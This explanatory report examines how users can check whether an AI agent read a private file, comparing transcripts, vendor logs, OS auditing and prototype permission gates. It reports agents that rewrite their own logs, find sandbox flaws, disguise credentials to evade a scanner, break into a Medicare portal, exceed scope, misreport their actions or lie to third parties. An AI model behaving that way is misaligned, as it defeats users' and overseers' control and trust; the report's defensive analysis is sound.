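| Cowork's event export | The agent's program | Tool calls; file paths only with an extra setting | When an administrator sets it up | As long as the organisation chooses | Whoever runs the organisation's storage |
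| Anthropic's audit log for organisations | Anthropic | No, only actions by members and administrators | Not stated | Exports go back 180 days | Not stated |
| Anthropic's server transcripts | Anthropic | Text that reached Claude | When an Enterprise customer turns on the Compliance API | Six years by default | Anthropic holds it; the customer can only read it |
| OpenAI's compliance logs for Codex | OpenAI | Unclear for work on the user's computer | Not stated | Up to 30 days | Not stated |
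| AgentWall's log | AgentWall | Yes, for calls that pass through it | After installation | Across sessions; no limit stated | Not tested |
| macOS unified log | macOS and applications | Permission decisions, but not ordinary file reads | Always on | Usually days or weeks | An administrator can erase it |
| File access time | The file system | One time, without the program's name | Depends on the system's settings | Until the next update | Programs running as the file's owner |
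| File auditing on macOS | A security tool, using events from macOS | Yes, when a program opens a file | When someone installs and starts the tool | Depends on the tool | An administrator |
| File auditing on Windows | Windows | Yes, if the rule includes reads | When an administrator turns it on for the file | Until newer events overwrite it | An administrator |
| File auditing on Linux | The kernel and an audit service | Yes, when a program opens the file for reading | When an administrator adds a rule for the file | Until newer logs replace it | An administrator |

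None of these records depends on the app approval, so each could cover the time before 14:05 if it was already being kept. On a personal Mac with default settings, the user would have only the transcript, the unified log and perhaps a useful access time. The agent may be able to change the transcript, the unified log leaves out ordinary reads, and the access time doesn't identify the program. Anyone who wants a log of file reads that doesn't come from the agent has to set it up beforehand.

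### The transcript on the user's computer

Claude Code keeps its transcripts in a hidden folder inside the user's home folder. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, which documents a tool for collecting these transcripts, says they contain the user's prompts, Claude's replies, and the full inputs and results of tool calls. Cowork also stores the history of local sessions on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* notes that a company's administrators can't delete this history centrally.

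If Claude opened the tax file with its file tool at 13:20, the transcript should contain the file's path and text. It can be harder to spot that a shell command read the file. A command that searches every file in Documents for the word "total" doesn't include the tax file's name, although its results may include lines from the file. A script that adds up one column may leave only the command and the sum in the transcript. So the user has to look for commands that could have read the file, as well as for the file's name.

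In an operating system, the kernel writes the audit trail, so an ordinary program can't edit the record of its own actions. Li and colleagues point out that an agent's program writes its own transcript, in files that the agent's tools may be able to change. In their tests, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their transcripts in the most permissive mode. Gemini CLI blocked the attempt, but only because a filter rejected that form of shell command, not because the file had any specific protection.

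The researchers also added an invented record to saved sessions. When they resumed the sessions, all three products loaded it as a message from the user in all eight runs each. The products ignored records in the wrong format, but they didn't check where a correctly formatted one came from. Codex CLI's automatic reviewer has a similar weakness, since it stores its decisions in a file that the agent can write to.

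These experiments show that an agent can change its records, but not that agents do so to hide what they read. Changing the records requires write access to the user's files, which an agent has in a permissive mode, as do many other programs. An entry for a read at 13:20 is still good evidence that the read happened, because few people would have a reason to invent one. A missing entry is weaker evidence that no read happened, since something may have deleted the entry.

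### What Anthropic records

At first, companies had no central record of what Cowork did. Its activity didn't appear in Anthropic's audit logs, Compliance API or data exports, which Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* calls the most critical reason for keeping the product switched off. On 11 August 2026, Anthropic added a way to retrieve sessions from users' computers, according to Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026). Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes this as a beta for Enterprise customers.

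Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* explains that the company's servers record each request as it arrives, without installing anything on the user's computer. An agent that edits its local transcript doesn't change the server's copy, so an investigator could find the alteration by comparing the two. Anthropic also marks any reply attributed to Claude that it can't match to one it recorded. But the mark covers only Claude's side of the conversation, so it might not expose an invented user message like the ones Li and colleagues added.

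Server transcripts are best at showing which text entered the model's context. They cover the requests that reached Claude and its replies, but not events on the user's computer. If a program on that computer read the tax file and sent nothing to Claude, the server has no record of that.

They also leave out images. If a tool returned a screenshot at 13:40 showing part of the tax sheet, the company would see only a note that the result contained a non-text item. The matching tool call stays in the transcript and might show that the item was a screenshot, but not what was in it. The Compliance API also cuts the text of each tool result at 10,000 bytes by default. A reviewer looking for tax figures near the end of a long search result has to request the longer version, which goes up to about a megabyte.

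Timing can also be a problem, because every message from one request has the same timestamp. In Anthropic's example of a Cowork session, Claude calls its file tool at 14:02:11, and the result is stamped 14:02:38, the time of the next request. Cowork could have read the file at any point in those 27 seconds. If the user had clicked "Allow" during that interval, the transcript alone could not show whether the click or the read came first.

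Like a first prompt, a session's recorded start time can mislead, because the session may have begun earlier. If a company turned on the Compliance API at 14:05, a session that had been running since 13:00 would have a recorded start time of 14:05 or later. The recorded time also gets later as the oldest requests pass the retention limit. Anthropic leaves out some sessions entirely, including those that use Claude Code through another company's cloud platform and those with zero data retention, where the developer doesn't keep the content.

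The owner of the tax file may not be able to get any of these server transcripts, because they require an Enterprise plan. Anthropic offers computer use on its individual plans. According to its help page, Team and Enterprise customers don't have the feature, but its page for those customers describes a gradual rollout, so one of the pages is probably out of date. Even an Enterprise customer with computer use would get placeholders instead of the screenshots.

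Anthropic may keep the screenshots themselves for a time. Its page *What personal data will be processed by Computer use?* gives a default limit of 30 days, but it covers commercial customers and describes an earlier version that only developers could use. When Cowork works in a browser, Anthropic can also keep a copy of the latest screenshot with its record of an automated safety check. Neither page describes a way for the user to retrieve these images.

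#### Events sent to the organisation

Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes another record, which a company stores on its own systems. The record includes whether the user approved or rejected an action, or whether Cowork went ahead under existing permissions, which would help an investigator reconstruct the grants of access.

The company receives nothing until an administrator chooses a destination for the export. Anthropic adds that sessions already running keep their old settings, and that the export doesn't cover Claude Code sessions in the desktop application. By default, current versions send the paths of folders the user has connected, but not of the files Claude reads. An administrator has to turn on the capture of tool details to get the file paths. A company with the default settings might therefore learn that Claude had access to Documents and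 used a tool at 13:20, but not that it opened the tax file.

Anthropic's ordinary audit logs show even less about what an agent read. Its *Access audit logs* explains that exports identify chats by number and omit their titles and contents.

### What OpenAI records for Codex

OpenAI's *Governance* states that the company's Compliance API exports detailed activity logs for Codex. *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the logs include prompts, responses, users and times, and that OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days.

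It is unclear whether OpenAI's compliance logs cover Codex's work on the user's own computer. In its account of how its employees use Codex, OpenAI says that its login settings, including those for the command line, make Codex activity available in these logs. But in *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case*, the security company PromptArmor quotes OpenAI as stating that "Usage in local environments is not available", and concludes that the Compliance API doesn't cover the desktop application, the command line or the code editor extension.

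OpenAI's *Admin Setup* adds that the command-line version and the editor extension of Codex have zero data retention under ChatGPT Enterprise, which would leave OpenAI with little content from them to export. OpenAI may have changed what its exports cover between these statements, or it may export some activity without the content. A company could check its own account by giving Codex a harmless local task and looking for it in the next export.

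These descriptions don't specify what happens to screenshots from computer use. OpenAI says only that the user's ChatGPT data controls apply to them.

Codex can also send events to a company's own systems. *OpenTelemetry events*, by the contributor vishnu-oai, lists approval decisions and the result of every tool call among these events. The export is off by default, so someone who first hears of it at 14:05 can't use it to check what happened at 13:20.

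### AgentWall's log of individual actions

To make audit records trustworthy, Li and colleagues call for a log outside the agent that accepts new entries but no changes to existing ones, and that links each action to the input that caused it. AgentWall is a partial step towards this. It sits between an agent and tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting the two, and also has a version that plugs into OpenClaw.

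When the agent proposes an action, AgentWall checks it against rules and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. It then logs the time, the decision, the tool or command, and whether a rule or a limit on the number of calls determined the outcome. It also logs reads that a rule allows without a prompt, which is the record the owner of the tax file would need.

Aravind tested AgentWall 0.8.1 on a Mac, using a script that sent 14 cases directly to it. AgentWall made the expected decision in 13. For example, it allowed a read inside the project folder and blocked reads of a private login key and cloud credentials. In the remaining case, a broader rule matched the beginning of a deletion command, so AgentWall blocked the command when it should have referred it to the user. The log contained all 50 decisions from the test session. When the script made 35 calls against a limit of 30, the log correctly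 showed 30 allowed calls and 5 blocked.

The log was therefore complete for the calls that reached AgentWall. No real agent took part, so the test can't show how many of an agent's reads would reach AgentWall. Aravind acknowledges that protection weakens if an agent can act by another path. A screenshot or a built-in file tool that doesn't use MCP could be one.

Aravind also calls the log tamper-evident, meaning that changes to it would be detectable. But the paper doesn't describe signatures or any other way to detect changes, and it reports no attempt to alter the log. An agent with another way to access the disk might be able to edit the log, much as it can edit a transcript.

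### Records from the operating system

The unified log, where macOS and its applications record events, can help show when a permission was granted. In tests, Oakley found entries for the consent request and the user's answer, but no permission decision when access came through a folder chosen in a file panel. An entry for consent to Documents at 13:10 would show that the agent's program could read the tax file from then on. A missing entry would be much weaker evidence that the program could not read the file.

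File access times can miss an agent's read because operating systems often skip updating them to save work. Linux normally changes the access time only if the file has changed since the last recorded read, or if that read is more than a day old. Suppose the user opened the tax file at 09:00, made no changes, and the agent read it at 13:20. The access time could still be 09:00. Macs also skip some updates by default, and Windows may have access time updates turned off.

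If a file's access time is 13:20, some program probably read it then, but that may have been a backup program or a search indexer. The "Last opened" date in the Mac's Finder separately records when someone last opened the file in an application. A shell command doesn't normally change that date.

File auditing is much more informative. On Windows, an administrator can turn on auditing for the tax file, and the security log will record which account and program tried to read it. A Linux administrator can add a similar rule. On the Mac, Apple turned off its older audit system by default in macOS 14, but security tools can receive a notification from macOS whenever a program opens a file. All of these methods detect access by a shell command as well as by a file tool, because both have to open the file through the operating system.

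The program named in the log may be a shell or a script that the agent started, so the investigator also needs to know what launched it. This is easier to determine in Windows' agent workspace, where the agent has its own account. Anthropic also has a beta feature that lets companies run their security software inside the virtual machine where local Cowork sessions execute code. The software reports activity inside that machine, so it would miss a screenshot of an application running on the user's desktop.

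### Investigating the tax file

The user should stop the agent before looking for evidence, and should not ask it to investigate. If the user gave the agent the tax number to search for, that number would enter the transcript, and the agent might open the tax file during the search. The records that are easiest to lose should come first:

1. Note the file's access time before opening the file, since opening it may replace the time.
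2. Save the unified log for the period, before macOS discards old entries. Look for permission decisions about the agent's program and the terminal.
3. Copy the transcripts of every session that was active before 14:05, including those of sub-agents. Search the copies for the file's name, its contents and commands that could have read the whole folder.
4. If the computer belongs to an organisation, ask its administrators for server transcripts and exported events.
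5. Check any file-access log that was already running.

The user should also list the earlier grants, because the records may show a read without showing whether the user had allowed it.

| Record | What a hit would support | What an empty result would support |
|---|---|---|
| Access time | Some program read the file at about that time | Very little, because the system may have skipped the update |
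| Unified log | The agent's program asked for, received or was refused access to a folder | Very little, because some access leaves no entry |
| Agent's transcript | The agent read the file, and the result may show which text the model received | The recorded tool calls contain no visible read |
| Anthropic's server transcript | Text from the file reached Claude | No such text in the captured part of the session; images remain unknown |
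| File-access log | A particular program opened the file at that time | No program opened this copy of the file, if the log was complete |

Suppose the access time is 13:20. The transcript shows that a shell command searched Documents for "total" in the same minute and returned two lines from the tax file. This is good evidence that those two lines entered the model's context 45 minutes before the spreadsheet approval. The rest of the file may never have reached the model, even though the search program read through it.

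This still doesn't prove that the agent broke a rule. If the user trusted the whole Documents folder at 13:00, that grant covered the search. Hyrax makes the same point about Anthropic's transcripts, which record activity but can't show whether anyone had properly authorised the access.

#### When the records are empty

If the transcript contains no trace of the tax file, the agent may not have read it. But a script may have read the file without printing its name, a screenshot may have captured it, or the relevant session may no longer exist. The agent or another program may also have changed the transcript. The earlier probability example depends on how often a transcript would miss a read, which the user can't easily estimate.

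An empty file-access log would be much stronger evidence if an administrator had set it up before installing the agent. The log would cover every program that opened the file, whichever tool the agent used, and an agent without administrator rights couldn't normally edit it. If the log was complete, the user could conclude the agent didn't open that copy of the file before 14:05.

The user can test the log by opening the tax file and seeing whether an entry appears. This confirms only that the log works now, so the user would also need to look for gaps around restarts and changes to the audit rules. A tool that checks the computer at intervals is less reliable than one that receives every event. In one experiment, Li and colleagues repeatedly sampled the running programs and missed one of 15 short-lived helper programs. A quick read of a small file could fall between samples in the same way.

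Even a complete file-access log would not show whether the agent took a screenshot of the open tax sheet or read a copy on Google Drive. The user would also need evidence about screenshots and the storage service's own records for the Drive copy.

### Asking the model whether it read the file

The simplest check is to ask the agent, "Did you read my tax file before I clicked Allow?" The model would answer from the text in its current context, which may not include earlier sessions, a sub-agent's work or the full text of a conversation that the program has shortened. The program may also have read the file and removed its contents before the model received anything. In these cases, the model could wrongly answer "no" even if it reports its context accurately.

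Tools can also give a model false information about what happened. When Li and colleagues had Claude Code stop a background task, the tool reported success, but the process continued in all five runs. A model that repeated the tool's result would give the user a false answer. In another experiment, the agents accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs, so a model's account of when it read a file could also be wrong.

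Models sometimes invent actions as well. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the research organisation Transluce found that an early version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code when it had no tool to do so. It often defended these claims when users questioned them. A model could also claim to have checked its logs without opening them.

Models can also leave out information that influenced them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions and examined cases where the hints had changed the models' answers. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The study measured what the models volunteered and did not test how they answer a direct question about a file. Both studies used models from early 2025, so current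 models may do better or worse.

A model's answer can still help the user investigate. If it describes a search of Documents at 13:20, the user knows where to look in the transcript. If it includes a figure that appears only in the tax file, and the model has no access to files or accounts while answering, the model must have received that figure earlier by some route. The user would still need another record to find out whether that happened before 14:05.

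## Why missing hard boundaries are a safety problem

A record may reveal that an agent read the tax file, but by then the agent has the figures. Preventing the read takes a hard boundary, meaning a limit that code outside the model enforces and that neither the model nor its tools can skip or change. For many kinds of access, today's agents have no such limit. The argument that this makes them unsafe goes like this:

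1. Agents sometimes try to reach data that their users don't want them to reach.
2. Some of these attempts succeed if the only obstacle is the model's training, its instructions or a reviewing model.
3. The data can then influence what the agent does next, or leave the computer.
4. The user may not find out for weeks, and can't undo the read.

The argument doesn't assume a hostile agent. Most of the permission systems in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that define a threat treat the agent as the threat, but only because it can make things up or follow injected instructions.

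### Where unwanted access comes from

The simplest cause would be a mistake. Suppose the user tells the agent at 13:00 to leave anything about taxes alone, and an hour later the agent has forgotten. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, although further training helped.

Prompt injection is another cause. The model receives the user's request and the text of the invoices in the same context, and Michael and Roesner think agents will inevitably mix up instructions and data.

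An agent can also exceed its authorised scope while working on the task the user gave it. For example, if the invoices don't add up to the expected total, the agent might look in the tax file for the missing amount.

A hard boundary around the tax file would work the same way in all of these cases, because it doesn't depend on why the agent wants the file. Training, by contrast, depends on the behaviour it is meant to limit, so an injected instruction that changes how the model behaves may also remove the caution that kept it away from the tax file. Anthropic trains Claude to be careful with sensitive data and to flag signs of prompt injection, but warns that such guardrails "aren't absolute" and are no substitute for blocking access to sensitive applications.

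A reviewing model is a partial exception, since it can catch the first model's errors. But it can also be wrong, as Anthropic's reviewer was about some of the disguised commands.

### Models that kept going after a refusal

OpenAI's post describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods and used internally in 2026. In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox, found one and posted the results on GitHub.

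OpenAI was monitoring the model's use and quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and several used it in their own entries.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions from the servers that ran an evaluation. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, the model disguised a login credential so the scanner wouldn't recognise it. It stated, to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. A user who answers permission prompts one at a time can likewise approve each step without seeing where the sequence leads.

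Earlier models had given up on the GitHub submission, so the flaw in the sandbox had caused no trouble. As with Anderson's tiger teams, the lack of escapes didn't show that the sandbox was secure.

In the Medicare case, an agent showed similar persistence outside its developer's own systems. Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and has a web portal for statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, it turned to the Medicare portal.

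An OpenAI agent had a legitimate reason to use the public statistics on an Australian Medicare web portal. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had run instructions on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

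The sandbox and the portal both had limits. In each case, code outside the model refused access, but the refusal failed because the code had a flaw. These incidents are good evidence that models sometimes push past a refusal, and they also show how difficult it is to build a hard boundary that holds. On a personal computer, where Claude Code reads files without approval, a much less persistent model could open the tax file without finding any flaw.

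#### When a new model is worse at staying within scope

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

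In some tests, the model also did not accurately report what it had done. A user who asked such a model whether it had read the tax file would have even less reason to trust its answer.

These were tests, not incidents on anyone's computer, and the news reports give no failure rates. But OpenAI had meant to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex, and Codex works on personal computers. The tests also show that limits that depend on training can get worse when the developer replaces the model, even if the user's settings and prompts stay the same. OpenAI did catch the problem before release, which is a point in favour of its testing.

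### How Muse gave out a home address

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in September 2026, and it runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises a later version with encryption that would prevent even Meta from accessing the user's data, which suggests that Meta could access it in the first version.

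Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. The Los Angeles Times article *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that Muse accepted an offer and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse falsely told him that Robb was there. Robb learned all this after the buyer's visit, within a day of putting Muse in charge.

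According to the headline of TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, Muse gave out the address without permission. But Robb explained that he had chosen "always allow" when he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer.

A check outside the agent can't protect data if the rule it applies is too broad. Code that strictly enforced "always allow" would also have let the address through. According to Techlicious, Meta has a separate system, Sentinel, that reviews every internet request before Muse sends it. If Sentinel worked as described, it approved the message with the address.

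A hard boundary might have helped more with another of Robb's sales. He had set a minimum price, but Muse apparently suggested to a buyer that he would accept $100 less. Meta acknowledged the error. A few lines of code could reject any offer below the minimum, whatever the model wrote.

The agent in this case already had the address for one purpose and used it in a way its owner didn't expect. The same thing could happen with files on a personal computer. An agent with the tax file in its context could put the user's income into an email about an unpaid invoice.

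### A disputed read on a Mac

Only one report here concerns data on a personal computer, and its facts are the least settled. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., installed Muse on a Mac and an iPhone. On 19 September 2026, Muse sent him an article idea based on a private conversation in Apple's Messages app, according to Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace*. Aten says he had never allowed Muse to read his messages.

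When Aten asked where the idea came from, Muse said it had seen notifications on his Mac. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reports that he then found Muse's synchronisation had reached row 187,462 of the Messages database. He took this as a sign that Muse could access thousands of messages. The number might instead be the position of the newest message, which would be little evidence of how many Muse had read.

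Meta denies that Muse read the messages without permission. It says the user has to turn on both Full Disk Access in macOS and a Messages connector in Muse. NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions* reports that Meta executive David Singleton said even a bug in the application couldn't bypass these protections. He also said Muse's explanation about notifications was wrong. Aten maintains that the setting was off and that Muse didn't appear in the Mac's Full Disk Access list.

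In *Muse privacy and trust* (2026), Manton Reece describes an independent test using a Mac application he develops, which, like Muse, runs without a sandbox. He added code that tried to read his Messages database, and macOS blocked the attempt. He then tried to make Terminal read the database, and macOS displayed a prompt that he thinks Aten would have noticed.

This makes a secret read of the database unlikely if Full Disk Access had always been off. That is harder to establish, and nobody has published a forensic analysis of Aten's Mac. Centrum.cz's possible explanations include a forgotten earlier permission, an error in the interface, a misreading of the synchronisation record and a real bug. If Aten had turned the permission on during set-up and later removed Muse from the list, both sides could be honestly describing what they know.

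Meta's best defence relies on a hard boundary that belongs to another company. Reece could test that boundary in his own application, without access to Muse's code or Meta's servers. If Meta had said only that it trained Muse not to read private messages, he could not have checked the claim this way.

### The delay between access and discovery

The table adds one incident that came to light much faster. During a training run on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline got past network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* gives the times.

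| Case | Where the data or system was | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | OpenAI's internal systems and GitHub | OpenAI, while monitoring the model's use | Not stated |
| Medicare portal | A government server | OpenAI, in a later review | At most 54 days; OpenAI notified Services Australia after 83 |
| OpenAI training run of 20 September | OpenAI's systems and a public chatbot | An automatic monitor | 15 minutes; OpenAI stopped the run about 2.5 hours later |
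| Muse and the home address | A Facebook account and Meta's cloud | The seller | Less than a day |
| Muse and the Messages database | A personal Mac, if the read happened | The journalist | Unknown |

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems did not detect the Medicare intrusion. OpenAI found it only because it began reviewing past activity after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The review covered billions of runs. OpenAI had documented the Medicare access by 12 August but waited until 10 September to email Services Australia's address for tip-offs from the public. According to Information Age, the agency's staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

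The two Muse users found out because the agent did something they could see. If an agent reads the tax file but never uses the figures, the user sees no such sign, and a home user has no security team to review old sessions. Known incidents therefore probably leave out many kinds of unnoticed access. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that such access is rare, though this doesn't show that it is common.

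### Objections to strict boundaries

#### Layered safeguards may make harm rare

A defender of current products can argue that no single safeguard has to be perfect. Anthropic combines training with app approvals, a blocklist and a scan for prompt injection. OpenAI paused its long-running model, trained it further and added a monitor that follows whole sessions and can stop them. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring access. The Medicare agent didn't have the usual safeguards, and even then the known damage was small.

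This is evidence that layers help. How much they help depends on whether they fail in the same cases. If training prevents 90% of unwanted reads and a reviewer catches 90% of the rest, 1% get through, but if the reviewer misses all the reads that training didn't prevent, 10% get through. A well-written prompt injection could mislead both the agent and the reviewer model.

OpenAI's results also come from a small set of replays, limited internal use and its own judgement of severity. In one of the cases its safeguards missed, a model explored its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to reach those of other employees, "without a good reason to do so". OpenAI may be right that this did little harm, but someone worried about what an agent reads would count the unnecessary exploration itself as harm.

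If one session in 100,000 led to an unwanted read, the owner of the tax file might reasonably accept the risk. But with a million users each running one session a day, there would be ten such reads a day, and the developer would probably hear about few of them.

#### Strict confinement makes agents less useful

Computer use is valuable largely because it works where nobody has built a safer connection. Anthropic's examples include a company's internal dashboard and other applications without connectors. An agent inside a virtual machine that contains only invoices can't use any of them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* notes that systems which divide work between models with different privileges struggle to stay flexible, and that enforcement by fixed rules only works if the rules are very exact. None of the 21 proposals it surveys fully combines fixed-rule enforcement, formally defined rules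 and little work for the user.

Developers face the same trade-off in training. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to abandon difficult tasks, and Jain said it was hard to keep a model within its scope while letting it push through obstacles. A model that stops at every obstacle is safer, but people may not want to use it.

The objection is strong against confining everything an agent does, but much weaker against blocking a few files or applications that a task doesn't need, such as the tax file in the invoice task. Anthropic already advises users not to let computer use access banking, healthcare or government applications, so blocking those in code by default would mostly remove uses that the company recommends against. Users would still have to identify sensitive files in advance, and someone who wants help with their taxes would have to allow access to the blocked files.

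#### Ordinary programs already have broad access

People install backup programs that read every document they own, and few ask for proof that the programs do nothing else. Reece points out that many people believe Instagram listens through their phone's microphone, although nothing supports this. It would be unfair to treat every agent with broad access as if it had misused that access.

The developer of a backup program decides in advance what the program does with each file, but an agent's next step depends on the text it has just read. A sentence in an invoice can therefore redirect it. Ordinary programs can have flaws that a malicious file exploits, but an agent can follow an injected instruction even if its code has no flaw.

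Operating systems also limit what ordinary programs can access. Reece found that macOS kept his own application out of the Messages database. The Los Angeles Times reports that Apple announced further controls on 2 October 2026 because agents could reach mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding".

Some of the data also belongs to people who never chose to use the program. Veronica Rivera, who researches security and privacy at Georgia Tech, points out that an agent reading someone's inbox also reads what friends and family wrote to them. The tax file may contain the income of a spouse who never saw the prompt.

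## Prototypes that enforce permissions outside the model

*How Agents Ask for Permission* surveyed 21 of the ways researchers have proposed to put a check between an agent and the user's data. The prototypes described here place the check in the file system, in front of an application's data, or in front of each action. A check could settle the question about the tax file only if it covered reads as well as writes, could not be bypassed, and recorded the reads it allowed.

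### YoloFS: a file system that asks before a read

Every program that opens a file on disk has to go through the file system, so a check there works the same way for a shell command and a script. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, built such a check for Linux after studying 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 77 of them, the rules for an agent's built-in tools failed because they didn't apply to shell commands. In another report, a user asked for a file in the project and the agent searched the whole home folder.

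Each command that the agent runs can access the disk only through YoloFS. When a command tries to open a file, YoloFS looks up the rule for that path or, if there is none, for the nearest parent folder that has one. A rule can allow everything, block everything, allow only reading, or allow reading but ask before a write. The remaining rule, "ask", pauses the command and shows the user the path, the operation and the name of the program. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses the operation.

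The gate therefore covers reads as well as writes. By default, commands can use the project folder freely, and YoloFS prompts the user before they open anything else in the home folder. If the user started the agent in the invoices folder, a search of Documents at 13:20 would stop when it tried to open a file outside that folder. If the user started the agent in Documents, the tax file would be part of the project and the agent could open it without a prompt. Listing a folder needs no permission, so the agent could learn the tax file's name either way.

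YoloFS can allow writes more freely because it can undo them. It stages every change by keeping the new version in a separate store and leaving the real file alone until the user reviews and commits the changes. The agent can't commit them itself. A journal records each change in order. After every command, YoloFS marks a snapshot in the journal and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot, which YoloFS rebuilds by replaying the journal.

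#### What the tests measured

Zhong and colleagues first gave agents 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a tool meant to check code for mistakes deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and reversed it in 8. It accepted the changes in the remaining 3. In one of these, a script copied the source folder and deleted the original, which Claude took for a normal part of the job. The user could still have rejected the changes in all 3 before they reached the real files.

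All 11 tasks were about damage to files, and none tested whether YoloFS stops an agent from reading a secret, so the result of 8 out of 11 doesn't measure the protection the tax file needs.

The other test comes closer, with 112 routine tasks that each involved one operation, such as reading, copying or searching, on a path inside the project, outside it or behind a link. A script played the user and approved every request.

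| Set-up | Tasks completed | Prompts per task | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 | 2.9 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's prompts without reducing the number of tasks it completed. YoloFS never prompted for paths inside the project. For links that led outside, it averaged 0.8 prompts per task, so a forgotten link from the invoices folder to the tax file would probably trigger a prompt. Reading and writing large files took about as long as on an ordinary Linux file system. Because the script approved every prompt, the test shows how often YoloFS prompts but not what happens after a refusal.

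#### Dating a read with YoloFS

Suppose YoloFS prompts the user at 14:05 for permission to let a command read the tax file. The prompt names the file, which makes it more useful than a prompt about a spreadsheet application. The prompt also means that no rule currently lets the agent read the file. The user might have approved a single read at 13:20, which leaves no rule behind, but the journal would record that approval, as it does changes to the rules. If the journal shows no approved read, and no rule ever allowed one, then no command run through YoloFS in that session opened the file.

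The journal is much less help if a rule did allow reading, because it records only accesses that led to a prompt or a refusal. If a rule let the agent read Documents from 13:00 to 13:50, the user could see the rule but not whether the agent had used it. Rejecting a session's changes also clears its journal, so a user who wants to keep the entries needs to save them first.

Zhong and colleagues left out everything that isn't a file, including the screen and online accounts. It is also unclear how much of an agent's own file tool YoloFS covers. Its connection to Claude Code redirects the agent's commands, and the researchers told agents to use shell commands in the routine tasks, so a file tool that runs inside the agent's program would need its own test. YoloFS works only on Linux, so Mac owners can't install it.

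### AC4A: permissions for parts of an application's data

The agent may reach an online copy of the tax file through a connector or a browser, so access to that copy needs to be checked somewhere else. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system that can give an agent access to one month of a calendar instead of the whole account.

A permission in AC4A pairs a resource with an action, such as reading June 2026. The application's developer arranges the resources in a hierarchy, so that a permission for 2026 covers every month in it, and supplies a function that works out what each request needs. AC4A then subtracts what the user has granted:

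Remaining = Need − Granted

The request goes through only if nothing remains. In the calendar example, the user starts with no permissions and asks the agent to find free time in June 2026.

1. The request needs to read June. The user has granted nothing, so June remains and AC4A blocks the request.
2. The user grants read access to June. The agent tries again and gets the calendar.
3. The agent asks for July. The permission for June covers none of it, so AC4A blocks the request.
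4. The agent tries to add an event on 29 June. The date is within June, but the user has granted reading and not creating, so AC4A blocks this too.

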